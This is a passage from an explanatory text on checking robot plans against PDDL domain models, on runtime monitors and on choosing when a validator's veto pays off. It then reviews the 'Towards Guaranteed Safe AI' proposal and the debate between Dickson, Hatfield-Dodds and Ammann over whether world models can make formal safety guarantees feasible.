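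Kim and colleagues then damaged the PDDL files to see how much the program depended on them. Overall accuracy averages three measures of agreement with the team's plan, including the order of the actions.

| Information given to VAL | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct files | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| One patient and one robot missing | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| Missing rule that a robot must inspect a room before people enter | 81.1% | 84.2% |
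| No files | 76.8% | 73.4% |

The damaged files kept about two thirds of the benefit of the correct ones. The test was small, with 23 teams and one kind of damage at a time. It measured whether the program recovered what the team had agreed on, not whether the plan was safe. If the inspection rule is missing, VAL gives full weight to a plan that sends medics into a room nobody has checked for radiation.

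### Monitoring during execution

Even a good check before execution can't rule out later changes, such as a draught blowing a door shut. During execution, a *monitor* compares sensor readings with the conditions the plan requires, and stops execution or replans when they differ.

Comparing the whole state would cause needless stops, for instance when somebody turns on a light. It is enough to check what the rest of the plan requires. With positive conditions, let $N$ be the set of atoms needed after action $a$. For a valid plan, the set needed before it is

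$$(N \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

For the plan *open door, pick up, move to B, drop*, working backwards from the goal gives {robot in B, holding parcel} as the condition for dropping the parcel and {robot in A, holding parcel, door open} as the condition for moving. If the door blows shut after the robot has picked up the parcel, "door open" is false and the monitor stops the robot before it hits the door. Once the robot has passed through, the monitor ignores the door because dropping the parcel doesn't require it to be open.

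A monitor can detect a wrong initial state, a missing effect or outside interference, all of which an ordinary validator misses. But it compares sensor readings with conditions from the same domain model, so it can't detect a missing precondition until the action fails. An alarm is also useful only if the robot can do something about the problem, and although it can easily reopen a door, it can't repair the vase.

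### Choosing an arrangement

The costs of the two errors determine how reliable an accepted plan has to be. Let $L$ be the cost of running a plan that fails, $M$ the cost of rejecting one that works, and $q$ the probability that the plan works, given all the verdicts. Running the plan is the better choice if $(1-q)L < qM$, which means

$$q > \frac{L}{L+M}.$$

If damaging a parcel of clothes is twice as bad as rejecting a good plan, $q$ must be above 67%. In the earlier example, the validator's acceptance alone gives 69%, which is just enough. If breaking the vase is 200 times as bad as rejecting a good plan, $q$ must be above 99.5%, but acceptance by both independent checkers gives only 95%.

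The same costs show when it pays to give the critic a veto. With a share $p$ of correct candidates, and independent false rejections, the veto reduces expected cost if

$$(1-p)\,a_1(1-c)\,L > p\,(1-b_1)\,b_2\,M.$$

In the example, the veto is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than about a quarter of $M$ when the errors are independent, or more than 44% of $M$ when the critic accepts half of the plans that the validator wrongly accepts. If the critic accepts all of those plans, the veto is never worthwhile.

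How to use the validator's verdict also depends on how much the domain model can be trusted and how it is likely to be wrong. If the model probably lacks some preconditions but contains no false ones, the validator's rejections are still reliable and should remain a veto, but its acceptances need another check. If the model may be too strict, a veto can block the only plan that works, so it is better to treat the verdict as evidence, as Kim and colleagues did.

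| | Mistakes can be undone | Mistakes can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is well tested** | Let the validator decide and use the critic for advice on style | Give both a veto if unwritten rules matter |
| **The model is doubtful** | Treat the validator as evidence, monitor execution and repair the model | Use a deliberately strict model and have a person review accepted plans |
| **There is no model** | Use the learned critic and monitor the results | Have a person decide, or write a model of the dangerous actions first |

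Mistakes that can be undone are cheaper, and they also provide records for correcting the model.

### "Guaranteed safe" AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of checking to powerful AI systems in general. They ask for three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
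- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

In planning terms, these correspond to the domain model, the goal with its constraints, and the plan validator. The AI system may remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a scale that starts at level 0, which has no world model. Higher levels include learned simulators, models audited by experts, and finally models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no world model is needed.

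The main objection is that the world model can't be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software, but the result covered only faults in the program. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission to software. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while predicting a new virus's effects exactly would require simulating a human body for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals require are far beyond current science.

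Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Their first answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ also has to be estimated from evidence about the world, since the verifier can't prove it.

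They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That is plausible, but people might be unable to inspect the AI's model, or it might arrive too late to help. Their last answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can criticise and correct a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

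Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, gives a more detailed reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as its range of possible outcomes includes what does happen. For example, it can predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. A conservative domain model makes the same tradeoff, avoiding false acceptances but producing more false rejections.

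Ammann adds a monitor that switches to a backup controller when observations contradict the model. In one design, the checker only has to confirm, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state. It doesn't have to prove that the main system will always behave safely. Ammann considers the approach suitable for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

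In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible without being too cautious to be useful. He also complains that advocates call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that the work is important, but when they argue that it is feasible, they fall back on well-understood, closed domains, which exclude natural language. Both objections are serious. A model that forbids every action is safe, so the proposal needs demonstrations in which the model also permits enough useful actions.

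He is less convincing when he adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can reveal when it isn't.
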